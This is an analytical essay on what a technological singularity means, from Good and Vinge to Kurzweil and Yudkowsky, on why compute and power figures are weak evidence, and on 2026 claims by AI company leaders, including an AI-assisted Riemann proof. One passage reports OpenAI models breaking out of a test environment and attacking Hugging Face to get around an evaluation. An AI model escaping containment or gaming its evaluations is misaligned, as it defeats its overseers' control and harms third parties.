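# Whether compute and power milestones signal a technological singularity

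## What is a technological singularity, and who defined it?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological progress, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, outruns people's ability to predict what comes next. The idea dates to the 1950s. Mathematicians proposed it, science fiction writers took it up, and it now has its own literature, in which definitions vary. Some writers mean the speed of technical change. Others mean the arrival of a mind more intelligent than any person, or a runaway process in which machines design their own successors. For others, the main point is that forecasting stops working.

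The disagreement matters to anyone who hopes to use physical quantities to judge whether a singularity is approaching. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) describe their data centres in gigawatts of electrical power and their models by the number of arithmetic operations used to build them. Whether such figures are relevant to a singularity depends on which event the word refers to and what role computing capacity, or "compute", plays in it. Compute may be part of the definition, necessary for the event, or irrelevant to it.

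### From von Neumann's remark to Good's machine

An early use of "singularity" in this sense is known only secondhand, from Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) tribute to his friend John von Neumann in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*. Von Neumann, a mathematician whose work shaped the design of the first electronic computers, had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster, so that the world seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

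The exact wording can't be relied on much, because Ulam was paraphrasing von Neumann. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer about the first draft, Ulam (1957) also admitted that he had written it in haste to meet a deadline, though he expected to have time for changes. The remark says that technical change accelerates and then leads to a break so deep that ordinary life does not continue in a form we would recognise. One would have to observe both to identify a singularity in this sense. The second part is vague, though an obituary is perhaps the wrong place to look for precision. The remark mentions neither a thinking machine nor any quantity of computing, which is a little surprising given that von Neumann designed computers.

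The British statistician Irving John Good argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once people have designed a machine that is good enough, they can use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then occur in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he wrote that he thought the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a human baby would take many times the expense, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would take only a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it for a larger and far more economical design. By "explosive" Good meant that science would develop far faster than ever before, which could be measured, and he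 guessed that this would happen in 1978.

Later writers quote the third version. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
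2. The design of machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first step is a stipulation. The second is hard to dispute, although a new machine also needs factories and experiments, which are not intellectual activities in any ordinary sense. The third follows more firmly than it may seem. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine and it was the best they could design, then a designer that surpasses them could presumably design a better one.

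The fourth step needs a further premise about how much each machine improves on the last, which Good did not state. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but the gains could shrink at each round, and the series could level off not far above the first machine. In the 1962 paper he had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely.

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument in 2010 with a condition that goes some way towards filling the gap. As Muehlhauser (2012) reports it, Chalmers suggested that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if people produce it by an "extendible method", which is to say a method that is easy to improve and that yields more intelligent systems when someone improves it. An anecdote of Good's helps to show what the condition excludes. B. V. Bowden had remarked on British television in 1962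 that nobody need bother to build a machine merely as intelligent as a person, because the usual way of making human brains is easier. The usual way is not extendible. Parents who have one clever child do not thereby learn how to have a cleverer one. A neuron-by-neuron copy of a brain might leave its makers in the same position, with a working mind and no idea of what to change in it. By contrast, a learning program that became more intelligent each time engineers gave it more calculation to do would meet the condition, and compute would then be the means of meeting it. Even so, the condition concerns what the extra calculation brings about and not how much of it there is. (Good's own answer to Bowden was that a machine of merely ordinary attainments would indeed be uneconomical, but that for double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent.)

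Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't require any particular amount of hardware. His 1965 paper does estimate what the first one might need, but he kept these estimates separate from the definition and hedged nearly all of them. He estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each, would cost about a hundred billion dollars. He thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once, because the brain is far more parallel than any computer of the time was. He then partly retracted this, noting that neurons are unreliable and that the brain may spend much of its activity compensating for their failures, so a computer with reliable parts might get by with far fewer operations per second. He also changed his estimate of the number of neurons in the human cerebral cortex, from about ten billion in 1962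 to about five billion in 1965.

Good supposed that money and complication could substitute for ingenuity in building an ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that a well-designed machine of about 10⁹ (a billion) components might be educable to ultraintelligence, and that a much more carelessly designed one of about 10¹³ (ten trillion) might do equally well. The figures are only illustrative, but if a trade-off like this is possible, two machines could both meet the definition while differing in size by a factor of ten thousand, and no single component count would mark the threshold. Good also treated power consumption as something for the designer to keep down, observing that very cold circuits use little power and that this would be valuable in an ultraintelligent machine.

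To confirm that a machine meets Good's definition, someone would have to observe it far outdoing the best people across the whole range of intellectual work. To confirm the explosion, they would also have to observe machines designing better machines through several rounds without the gains petering out. Compute is a precondition only in that the machine has to run on something. The 1965 definition also sets a higher bar than the argument needs. The 1959 version requires only a machine that is good enough at design, which could start the process even if it were very bad at other intellectual work, such as writing poetry.

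### Superhuman minds or faster technology

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay prepared for a NASA symposium, Vernor Vinge combined von Neumann's term "singularity" with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He cited Ulam's report but remarked that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would only get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Later in the essay, he also used the word "essence" for the intellectual runaway that he expected superhuman minds to set off. The first could happen without the second, since a mind could surpass ours and still find it very hard to make a better one.

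Vinge listed four ways in which a superhuman intelligence might come about. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks together with their users might do so; a person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counts as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain itself. He expected much the same consequences in each case. Greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent beings on a still shorter time scale, and people would have to discard the models by which they understand their affairs. He expected all this within thirty years and, to be specific about the dates, said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain.

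Vinge defined the singularity in terms of intelligence and used hardware to estimate when it would come. The first three of his routes depend largely on better computers, and he based his date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware over the preceding decades. He thought it probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before there was hardware as powerful as a human brain, apart from the remote chance of a mind that ran very slowly on less. Because he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, he thought such machines would more likely arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than a brain. On this reasoning, compute is a precondition for the singularity, but a computer would match the brain in raw power some unknown time before it. Vinge even described how the singularity might never follow, with people owning some very powerful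 hardware on which nothing would ever "wake up".

Vinge also distinguished between weak and strong superhumanity. A mind like ours that merely ran faster would be weakly superhuman, while a strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. More operations per second would make a mind faster without changing its kind, so the number of operations is the wrong measure if people use "superhuman" in the strong sense. Vinge did list some symptoms that people might notice as the singularity drew near, but they concern jobs and ideas rather than machines' operating speeds.

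Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, returns to the pace of technology in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to the *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers about "friendly AI" released for comment, Kurzweil holds that people expect technology to advance in a straight line while information technology advances exponentially (with a constant doubling time), and that the pace may eventually be too much for anyone who has not raised their own intelligence by merging with machines. An entry on LessWrong, an online forum, gives his date for the singularity as 2045.

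Kurzweil bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Anders Sandberg sets out its steps in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. People use the more capable methods from one stage of progress to create the next, so the rate of progress rises. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, they also put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself rises. Any one approach, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, eventually reaches its limits, and a new approach takes over and keeps the growth going. The argument depends most on this last step, which is a generalisation from past changes of approach. Nothing in the mechanism guarantees that a successor will be ready when the present method reaches its limits.

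Kurzweil's definition requires change so rapid that unaided people fall behind it, though it doesn't specify which people or what they fall behind in. Compute is more central here than in any of the earlier definitions, because the price and power of computers supply some of the main curves that Kurzweil extends into the future, along with internet speed, gene sequencing and brain scanning. But compute does not define the event, since the world could reach every point on his computing curve on time while people still kept up. Technology could also race ahead without a superhuman mind appearing, which would satisfy Kurzweil's definition but not Vinge's. Vinge did not want to call that glut of riches a singularity. It is less clear how often the two definitions would give different results in practice because, as one commenter on the draft FAQ pointed out, Kurzweil's singularity includes AI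 as a major part and involves some of the same doubts about prediction as Vinge's.

### Sorting the definitions

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes on the dangers of AI and considers himself a follower of Good on this question, sorts the discussion into three schools, listed here with their advocates: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). He gives each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

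The core claim of Accelerating Change is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which can be used to predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. The core claim of the Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as you could not know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move unless you played chess as well as it did. The core claim of the third school is that technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence is the source of technology. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process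 surges far beyond the human level before it reaches any physical limit.

Good's fourth step was missing this premise of "more than one", and simple arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose each improvement leads on average to *k* more of the same size. If *k* is 0.9, the process produces 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or ten improvements in all, and dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements, and the rounds keep growing. Yudkowsky compares this with a chain of nuclear fissions going critical. The comparison explains the claim but does not support it, since nobody can infer the value of *k* for machine intelligence from the behaviour of uranium. Counting computers does not reveal *k* either. More compute might raise *k* by making the next improvement easier to find, or it might only make the first few rounds larger and leave *k* below one.

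Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past the creation of smarter-than-human AI to make a forecast for 2099. The forecaster is trying to predict what smarter minds will do, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon thesis. He is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace when, under the strong Intelligence Explosion thesis, it speeds up to the time scale of transistors. A steady curve of computing power can therefore date the singularity only for someone who accepts the strong claim of Accelerating Change. A believer in the intelligence explosion should expect the curve to fail once the predicted event has happened.

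The Event Horizon is the hardest of the three to test by observation. A commenter on the draft FAQ noted that people already have trouble modelling the future, and that our world is probably rather unlike the one experts predicted twenty-five years earlier. To treat failed forecasts as a sign of something new, one would therefore have to show that they failed because of a superhuman mind. The Deep Blue example is also weaker than it looks, because a poor player who cannot name the computer's next move can still predict with great confidence that it will beat him, and that is often the prediction one wants. The label is not quite Vinge's, either. The draft FAQ credited him with an analogy to the event horizon of a black hole, but another commenter replied that the 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons.

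Sandberg lists nine meanings in use and complains that writers, including Vinge, often combine several of them, which makes separate things that might well happen together look like one thing. The meanings below are his, and the observations and the role of compute follow from how he describes each one.

| Meaning | What someone would have to observe | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change alongside it | One of the growing quantities |
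| Self-improving technology | Better technology shortening the wait for the next improvement | A possible example, where computers help to design computers |
| Intelligence explosion | Systems that make themselves or their successors smarter, in a strong feedback loop | Precondition |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A mind smarter than any human | Precondition on the machine routes |
| Prediction horizon | A future that present knowledge cannot forecast, owing to rapid change or superhuman minds | Absent |
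| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, for example from humans to artificial successors | Absent |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection that pays more and more, becomes unstable and ends in a crisis | Absent |
| Inflexion point | Growth that stops speeding up and begins to slow down | One of the growing quantities |
| Infinite progress | A rate of progress that becomes infinite at a finite date | None that anyone could observe, since every stock of chips is finite |

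As Sandberg himself says, hardly anyone finds the last of these plausible, and he regrets that the mathematical sound of the word has led some people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The inflexion point definition reverses the usual picture, because it makes the singularity the moment after which things begin to slow down. Sandberg traces it to the FAQ of the Extropians (a futurist movement) and to the forecaster Theodore Modis. Yudkowsky objects that it comes with no argument for why that moment should be interesting beyond the definition itself. The same steep rise in computing would fit both a world approaching the inflexion point and a world with no such point ahead of it.

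Not every meaning of "singularity" requires acceleration. In one of Sandberg's simplest models, human intelligence stays constant at *X* while machine intelligence grows linearly, *Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt*. Machines overtake humans at *t* = (*X* − *a*)/*b*, without feedback or acceleration. This might still surprise people, because they judge differences in intelligence much more finely near the human level than far below it. The model is only a sketch and assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, but it shows that superintelligence could arrive without a singularity defined by acceleration.

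Forethought's more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion* classifies intelligence explosions by what AI systems have to improve to produce rapid and accelerating progress. In a software explosion, improving software alone is enough. The second type also requires better chip technology, and the third, a "full-stack" explosion, requires better chip production as well. The software loop would probably be automated first, because it has the shortest delays, and chip production last, because someone has to build new factories. Outsiders could hardly miss the surge in chipmaking during a full-stack explosion, but a software explosion could in principle take place inside existing data centres while the world's stock of chips grew at its ordinary rate or not at all.

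### Units, inputs and outputs

People who report compute milestones often confuse two quantities. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, so a count of FLOPs measures an amount of calculation. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Many writers use "FLOPS" for both, so readers have to check which one is meant.

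Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could together manage 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If they ran at full speed for a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, they would perform 8.64 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though real chips fall well short of full speed over a long job. A thousand of the same chips would do the same amount of work in a thousand days. A total in FLOP, such as a model's training compute (all the calculation that went into training it), therefore does not show how large a machine did the work. Nor does a data centre's FLOP/s rating show how much of its capacity went to any one model. The precision of the numbers also matters, since chips generally carry out more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers.

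Electricity has the same two quantities, a rate and a total, under less helpful names. The watt measures power, which is a rate of one joule of energy per second. A gigawatt is a billion watts. Multiplying power by time gives an amount of energy, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws one gigawatt continuously uses 24 gigawatt-hours in a day and 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours, in a 365-day year. "Gigawatts per year" is therefore not a unit of consumption, though it is sometimes used as one. A "one-gigawatt data centre" may be a site that can draw at most a gigawatt. If it runs at half load on average, it uses 4.38 terawatt-hours a year, but readers can't tell this from the headline figure.

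All four of these measure inputs, which are what people put into a machine. Chips and money are inputs too. An output is what the machine achieves with them, such as a proof that mathematicians accept, a working program, or a design for a better chip. Inputs and outputs are easy to confuse because each input is itself the product of something earlier. Electricity powers chips, the chips perform operations, and the operations train a model, which only then can do anything that someone might call intelligent. Engineers keep changing how much each stage produces from the one before it. If a new chip performs twice as many operations per joule, the same gigawatt provides twice the compute. If a new training method needs half the operations, the same compute can train two models instead of one.

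Muehlhauser, following Yudkowsky, defines intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used, where optimisation power is roughly the ability to steer the world towards what the agent prefers. Compute is one of those resources. If one system solves a set of problems with 10²⁴ FLOP and another solves the same set equally well with 10²⁵, the second is a tenth as intelligent, provided compute is the resource that counts. Not everyone will want to define intelligence this way, and people who lose their jobs to the second system may not care how efficient it is. Good's two machines, the ingenious one and the careless one, would score very differently on this measure, though both could be ultraintelligent by his own definition.

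## What signs have been proposed, and are they said to be present now?

An observation is a sign of an approaching singularity only if it is more likely when a singularity is near than when none is. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the observation's probability if a singularity is near by its probability if none is near. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence either way, however impressive it is.

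### How far a sign should move someone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a singularity is near, and then reads that a company has opened the largest data centre ever built. She gives such a milestone a 90% chance if a singularity is near and an 80% chance if it isn't, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build data centres. In 1,000 such cases, a singularity would be near in 100, and the milestone would happen in 90 of those. It would also happen in 720 of the other 900. A singularity is therefore near in 90 of the 810 cases where the milestone happens, so her estimate should rise from 10% to about 11%.

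Now suppose she sees something that has a 60% chance of happening if a singularity is near and a 10% chance if it isn't. It happens in 60 of the 100 worlds where one is near and in 90 of the 900 where one isn't, so the probability that one is near is 60 out of 150, or 40%. This observation was less likely than the data centre milestone in both kinds of world, but it raises her estimate more because its likelihood ratio is 6, while the milestone's is 1.125.

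| | Chance if a singularity is near | Chance if not | Her belief if it happens | Her belief if it fails to happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre milestone | 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| Rarer sign | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |

The last column shows that if companies had tried and failed to build the data centre, her belief would have fallen by about half, as much as if the rarer sign never appeared. Meeting a condition that a singularity probably needs can therefore be weak evidence for one, even though failing to meet it would be quite good evidence against.

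These percentages are only illustrations, and real ones would be guesses, because nobody has a record of past singularities. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes people ask how often they would see the same sign if no singularity were coming. It also shows how easily they can overcount evidence. Two independent signs with a ratio of 6 each would take her from 10% to 80%. But if one new AI model writes better programs and also proves harder theorems, those improvements share a cause and are closer to one sign than to two.

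A sign is also better evidence if people choose it before the event happens. If ten striking events were independent and each had a 10% chance of happening in a world with no singularity near, the chance of at least one happening there would be about 65%. Someone who waits for a striking event and then calls it the sign has learned very little from it. Vernor Vinge's signs are of interest partly because he published most of them long before anyone could check them.

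### The signs Vinge expected

In his 1993 essay, Vinge expected automation to replace increasingly high-level jobs. Programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already spared people much low-level drudgery, and he thought truly productive work would be left to an ever smaller elite, until the technological unemployment that others had predicted finally arrived. The automation of higher-level jobs is a weak sign, because machines had been taking over skilled work long before 1993 and would probably have continued to do so without a singularity. Lasting unemployment among highly skilled people is a stronger sign because it would be much rarer under ordinary progress, though a recession could produce something similar for a while.

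Vinge also thought that ideas would spread ever faster and that even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. When he began writing fiction, he found it easy to think of ideas that took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lead time seemed more like eighteen months. He acknowledged that he might be losing his imagination as he got older. The internet would have shortened the lead time whether or not a singularity was near, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure it, so the ratio is probably close to 1. The same goes for his remark that the idea of a singularity would become commonplace as the event drew near, since people would also talk about it more if companies were using it to sell products.

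Vinge expected the singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible, who might have thought they were only adjusting some parameters, so the event itself can't serve as a warning. But he also expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and wrote that we would be in the post-human era "a month or two (or a day or two)" later. If someone announces that a singularity in his sense has happened, the post-human era should therefore follow within roughly that time.

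Vinge's most useful sign is one that would count against a singularity. He suggested that if the singularity were not going to develop, hardware performance curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is more complex to design than the last, so if people couldn't automate the design work, they would eventually be unable to keep improving performance. He thought the result might look like a golden age and also be the end of progress.

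This sign is similar evidence to the data centre in the table. A levelling curve would have been real evidence against a singularity, but a curve that kept rising only rules out one way it could fail to happen. The rise would be more informative if automated design caused it. If companies sustained it by hiring more engineers and spending more money, it would show little about whether machines could take over the work.

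Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) makes the sign harder to interpret. In the scenario where hardware levels off, Vinge thought some kinds would very likely keep improving, such as large, simple structures like memory and digital signal processing circuits. AI chips are fairly similar, since much of their area consists of the same arithmetic unit repeated many times. Growth in AI computing might therefore continue for some time even in the scenario Vinge described as a failure. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he asked what the "killer app" would be if computing kept improving exponentially for a few more decades, and answered that it would be creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day people.

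By 2008 Vinge was more careful about trends. *The Singularity*, a special report of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Zorpette, Horgan and colleagues, 2008), ended with his essay "Signs of the Singularity". He conceded that using trends for outright forecasts invites embarrassment, but he thought that life's very long tendency towards greater complexity and the exponential improvement of computer hardware at least raised the possibility of a singularity. He called the hardware trend "enabling" and said its continuation depended on demand, which in turn depended on programmers finding good uses for the extra capacity.

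The essay's best sign comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who pictured the tasks that only people can do as land and the tasks that machines can do as a rising sea. The land was once a continent, and by the end of the 1900s only an archipelago was left. Vinge suggested that people ask whether any of the islands is safe from further flooding. This sign is useful because it depends on what machines achieve, whatever they run on. But ordinary automation also raises the sea, and many islands could disappear before anyone learned whether the last few would. The islands also have no defined sizes, so two people can agree on the water level and disagree about how much land is left.

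In 2008, Vinge listed five routes to a singularity, four of them close to those in his 1993 essay, and he expected the result to be more visible in some than in others. If humanity together with its networks and databases became a superhuman being, there might be no explicit evidence, and people could keep arguing about whether it had happened. The new route, which he called Digital Gaia, is a world full of tiny networked processors that together become superhuman. He thought this would be harder to deny because everyday things would behave so strangely. He also kept the possibility of a "hard takeoff", in which one successful experiment transforms the world within hours, according to the passage Gizmodo quoted from the essay. He supported this partly by comparing it to fast-spreading malicious software such as the Slammer worm. The comparison is weak because a worm spreads quickly by only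 having to copy itself.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who also wrote for the *Spectrum* report, recalled checking for one of these signs in 2007. He asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network of computers, and Norvig said that it had not. Brooks expected the singularity to be a period in which machines gradually became more intelligent, not a single event. He named four abilities that a machine with general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought that developing these might take ten years or a hundred. The list is specific, and Brooks wrote it well before today's machines existed, so he did not choose the signs to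 fit the news. Adding operations per second does not satisfy any item on it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote more bluntly in the same report that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that magically solves problems.

Two years later, Vinge (2010) noted in *The Technological Singularity* that computers had reached petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s). Hardware still seemed to be on the track that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted, so the negative sign had not appeared. As the starkest evidence of progress in classical AI, though, Vinge cited the way computer-run models and Bayesian statistical methods had taken over the sciences, rather than the petaflops. He expected applications such as driverless cars and machine translation to make the next few years interesting.

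Vinge said in the same talk that watching all this from year to year felt less like watching a trend than an avalanche. He considered the breadth of projects that might lead to a singularity one of the strongest arguments for it. Breadth strengthens the argument if the projects can fail independently, but to the extent that cheaper computing was driving all of them, they count as a single sign.

### Altman and Musk in July

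Several leaders of AI companies said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. In the statements that follow, none of them cites an amount of compute or electrical power as evidence.

"We are now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an interview on the Relentless podcast released on the weekend of 25 July, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Altman recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligent AI over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. This recollection describes a change in his expectations and isn't a measurement. In a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", he had argued that the transformation would be gradual and that people would come to treat each new capability as routine. His use of "singularity" is therefore closest to accelerating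 change, with superintelligence arriving at some point in the process.

The month or two that Vinge allowed has passed since July without a post-human era, but Altman never promised one. It is hard to say what would count as evidence against a gentle singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. New capabilities would also keep appearing if progress were merely fast, so any one of them is weak evidence of a singularity.

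Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and has his own AI company, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X in the same month. He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, including an incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get around an internal evaluation. He did not define the term in the post. The breakout is a result of a sort, since it required skill in software, but it is an odd one to choose because escaping a poorly secured environment does not require exceptional intelligence.

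Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not show a singularity. He said that escaping from the test environment would be one part of it, but the AI would also have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Neither had happened, because the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson is right about these facts, but Good and Vinge did not set the conditions he uses. A machine could meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence while doing exactly as it was told, and Good hoped it would be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

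### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the most developed case in his Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in Bangkok on 17 October. The text, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically increases the overall pace of scientific and technical progress, until people find it hard to keep up. Clark told the audience that convincing evidence had emerged during the year that the singularity had begun.

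Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Clark's definition is closer to Kurzweil's. In the quoted sentence, greater-than-human intelligence drives the faster progress, and Clark's definition leaves that condition out. He also predicted that science as a whole would speed up in the coming years. If that speed-up is the singularity, his evidence concerns its cause, and the singularity itself was still a prediction.

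All his evidence came from software and science. He said that AI systems were now more capable and efficient than the vast majority of the world's software engineers, and that Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. In mathematics he cited proposed solutions to several long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and some of the open questions left by Paul Erdős. In biology he cited viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and drugs in trials that AI had largely designed. He also said that AI systems could operate laboratory equipment remotely. He found it most telling that the same underlying technology, and often the same model, was behind most of these examples.

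The last point deserves the most attention. Specialised programs had beaten people at particular tasks for decades, and any number of them could exist without a singularity. A single system that improves at many unrelated tasks together is rarer, and Good's argument requires something like it because designing machines takes many skills. But it also means that Clark's examples are not independent, so multiplying their likelihood ratios as though they were would be a mistake.

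The examples vary in quality. The claim about engineers, if correct, closely matches Vinge's symptom of automation reaching higher-level jobs. The amount of code is a poorer measure, since people can have ten times as much code without ten times as many useful programs, and how much AI speeds up AI research is a separate question. Clark acknowledged that he was both describing these events and helping to bring them about, so he has a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make his examples false.

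The Navier–Stokes claim shows how hard it can be to assign credit. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and a question about their solutions is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars since 2000. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reported on 9 September that OpenAI had announced a solution the day before. Hours before that announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his dealings with OpenAI and his own progress with Levent Alpöge, which built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started. OpenAI had written out its results in full in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof step by step. Buckmaster had checked three of his results the same way and was holding back a fourth until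 its check was complete. If people had already brought the problem that close to a solution, a machine finishing it is weaker evidence of superhuman intellect, because a machine well short of superhuman might have managed it too. According to BBC News, as relayed in UA.News' *Інститут Клея не вирішив, чи дати $1 млн за розв’язання гіпотези Рімана*, people had not yet checked OpenAI's solution with the same confidence as the next claim to arrive.

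### The status of the Riemann proof

The next claim was the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859. It states that the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, its AI model, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he posted a four-page note and a link to computer code instead of an ordinary paper. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and produced roughly 17 million lines of Lean code.

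Reports disagree on whether the problem is solved, mostly because they address different questions. The first is whether the code proves what it states. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes a 21 November statement in which the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains a large shared library of formal mathematics, expressed "full confidence" in the proof. On the day of the announcement, James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medal winner, raised a further worry that the code might prove something subtly different from the hypothesis, though he put his confidence in the proof at 98 or 99 percent. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches Mathlib's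 statement of the hypothesis, and that separate proof checkers then validated the proof.

Later checks support the same conclusion. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions on 25 November, a readable one of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version the next day and found no errors, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT also had favourable results. The compact version is less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, which is a reason for caution about measuring AI's progress by the amount of code it writes, as Clark did in his lecture.

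No one fully understands the proof. Rubinstein has been writing an account for human readers with the help of three AI systems, but a 265-page version dated 22 November still lacks easy-to-follow proofs of several intermediate results. A figure of 250,000 pages also circulated. It was a joke by Alpöge, who apologised for it on 23 November, but The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* was still repeating it in December. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand. His objection is about etiquette, or perhaps about what mathematics is for, and doesn't dispute the proof's logic.

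Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, said that the institute had drawn up its prize rules "in a pre-AI era" and had not decided whether to award the money. The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), last revised on 4 December, calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven challenges. The headline of a Japanese news summary, Head Topics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, says in effect that the institute has accepted the solution. But according to the text, the institute has only moved the problem from its "unsolved" list to its "active" one, and still requires a suitable publication, a wait of at least two years and wide acceptance among mathematicians. The summary is unreliable, since it also credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, who died in 2019, but the rules it describes would explain why some outlets call the problem solved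 and others call it open. As of early December, the proof is best described as verified by computers, only partly understood by people, and not yet accepted by the institute for the prize.

### Musk in November, and LeCun's reply

On 22 November, Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). He was replying, at 11:26 UTC, to a post about the Riemann hypothesis by the commentator Liv Boeree (El Cronista, 2026). He named no model and offered no evidence in the post, but the day before he had called the proof a feat of superintelligence. His post uses the definition that Sandberg lists as the emergence of superintelligence, with the singularity following at once, and the evidence is a single result in mathematics.

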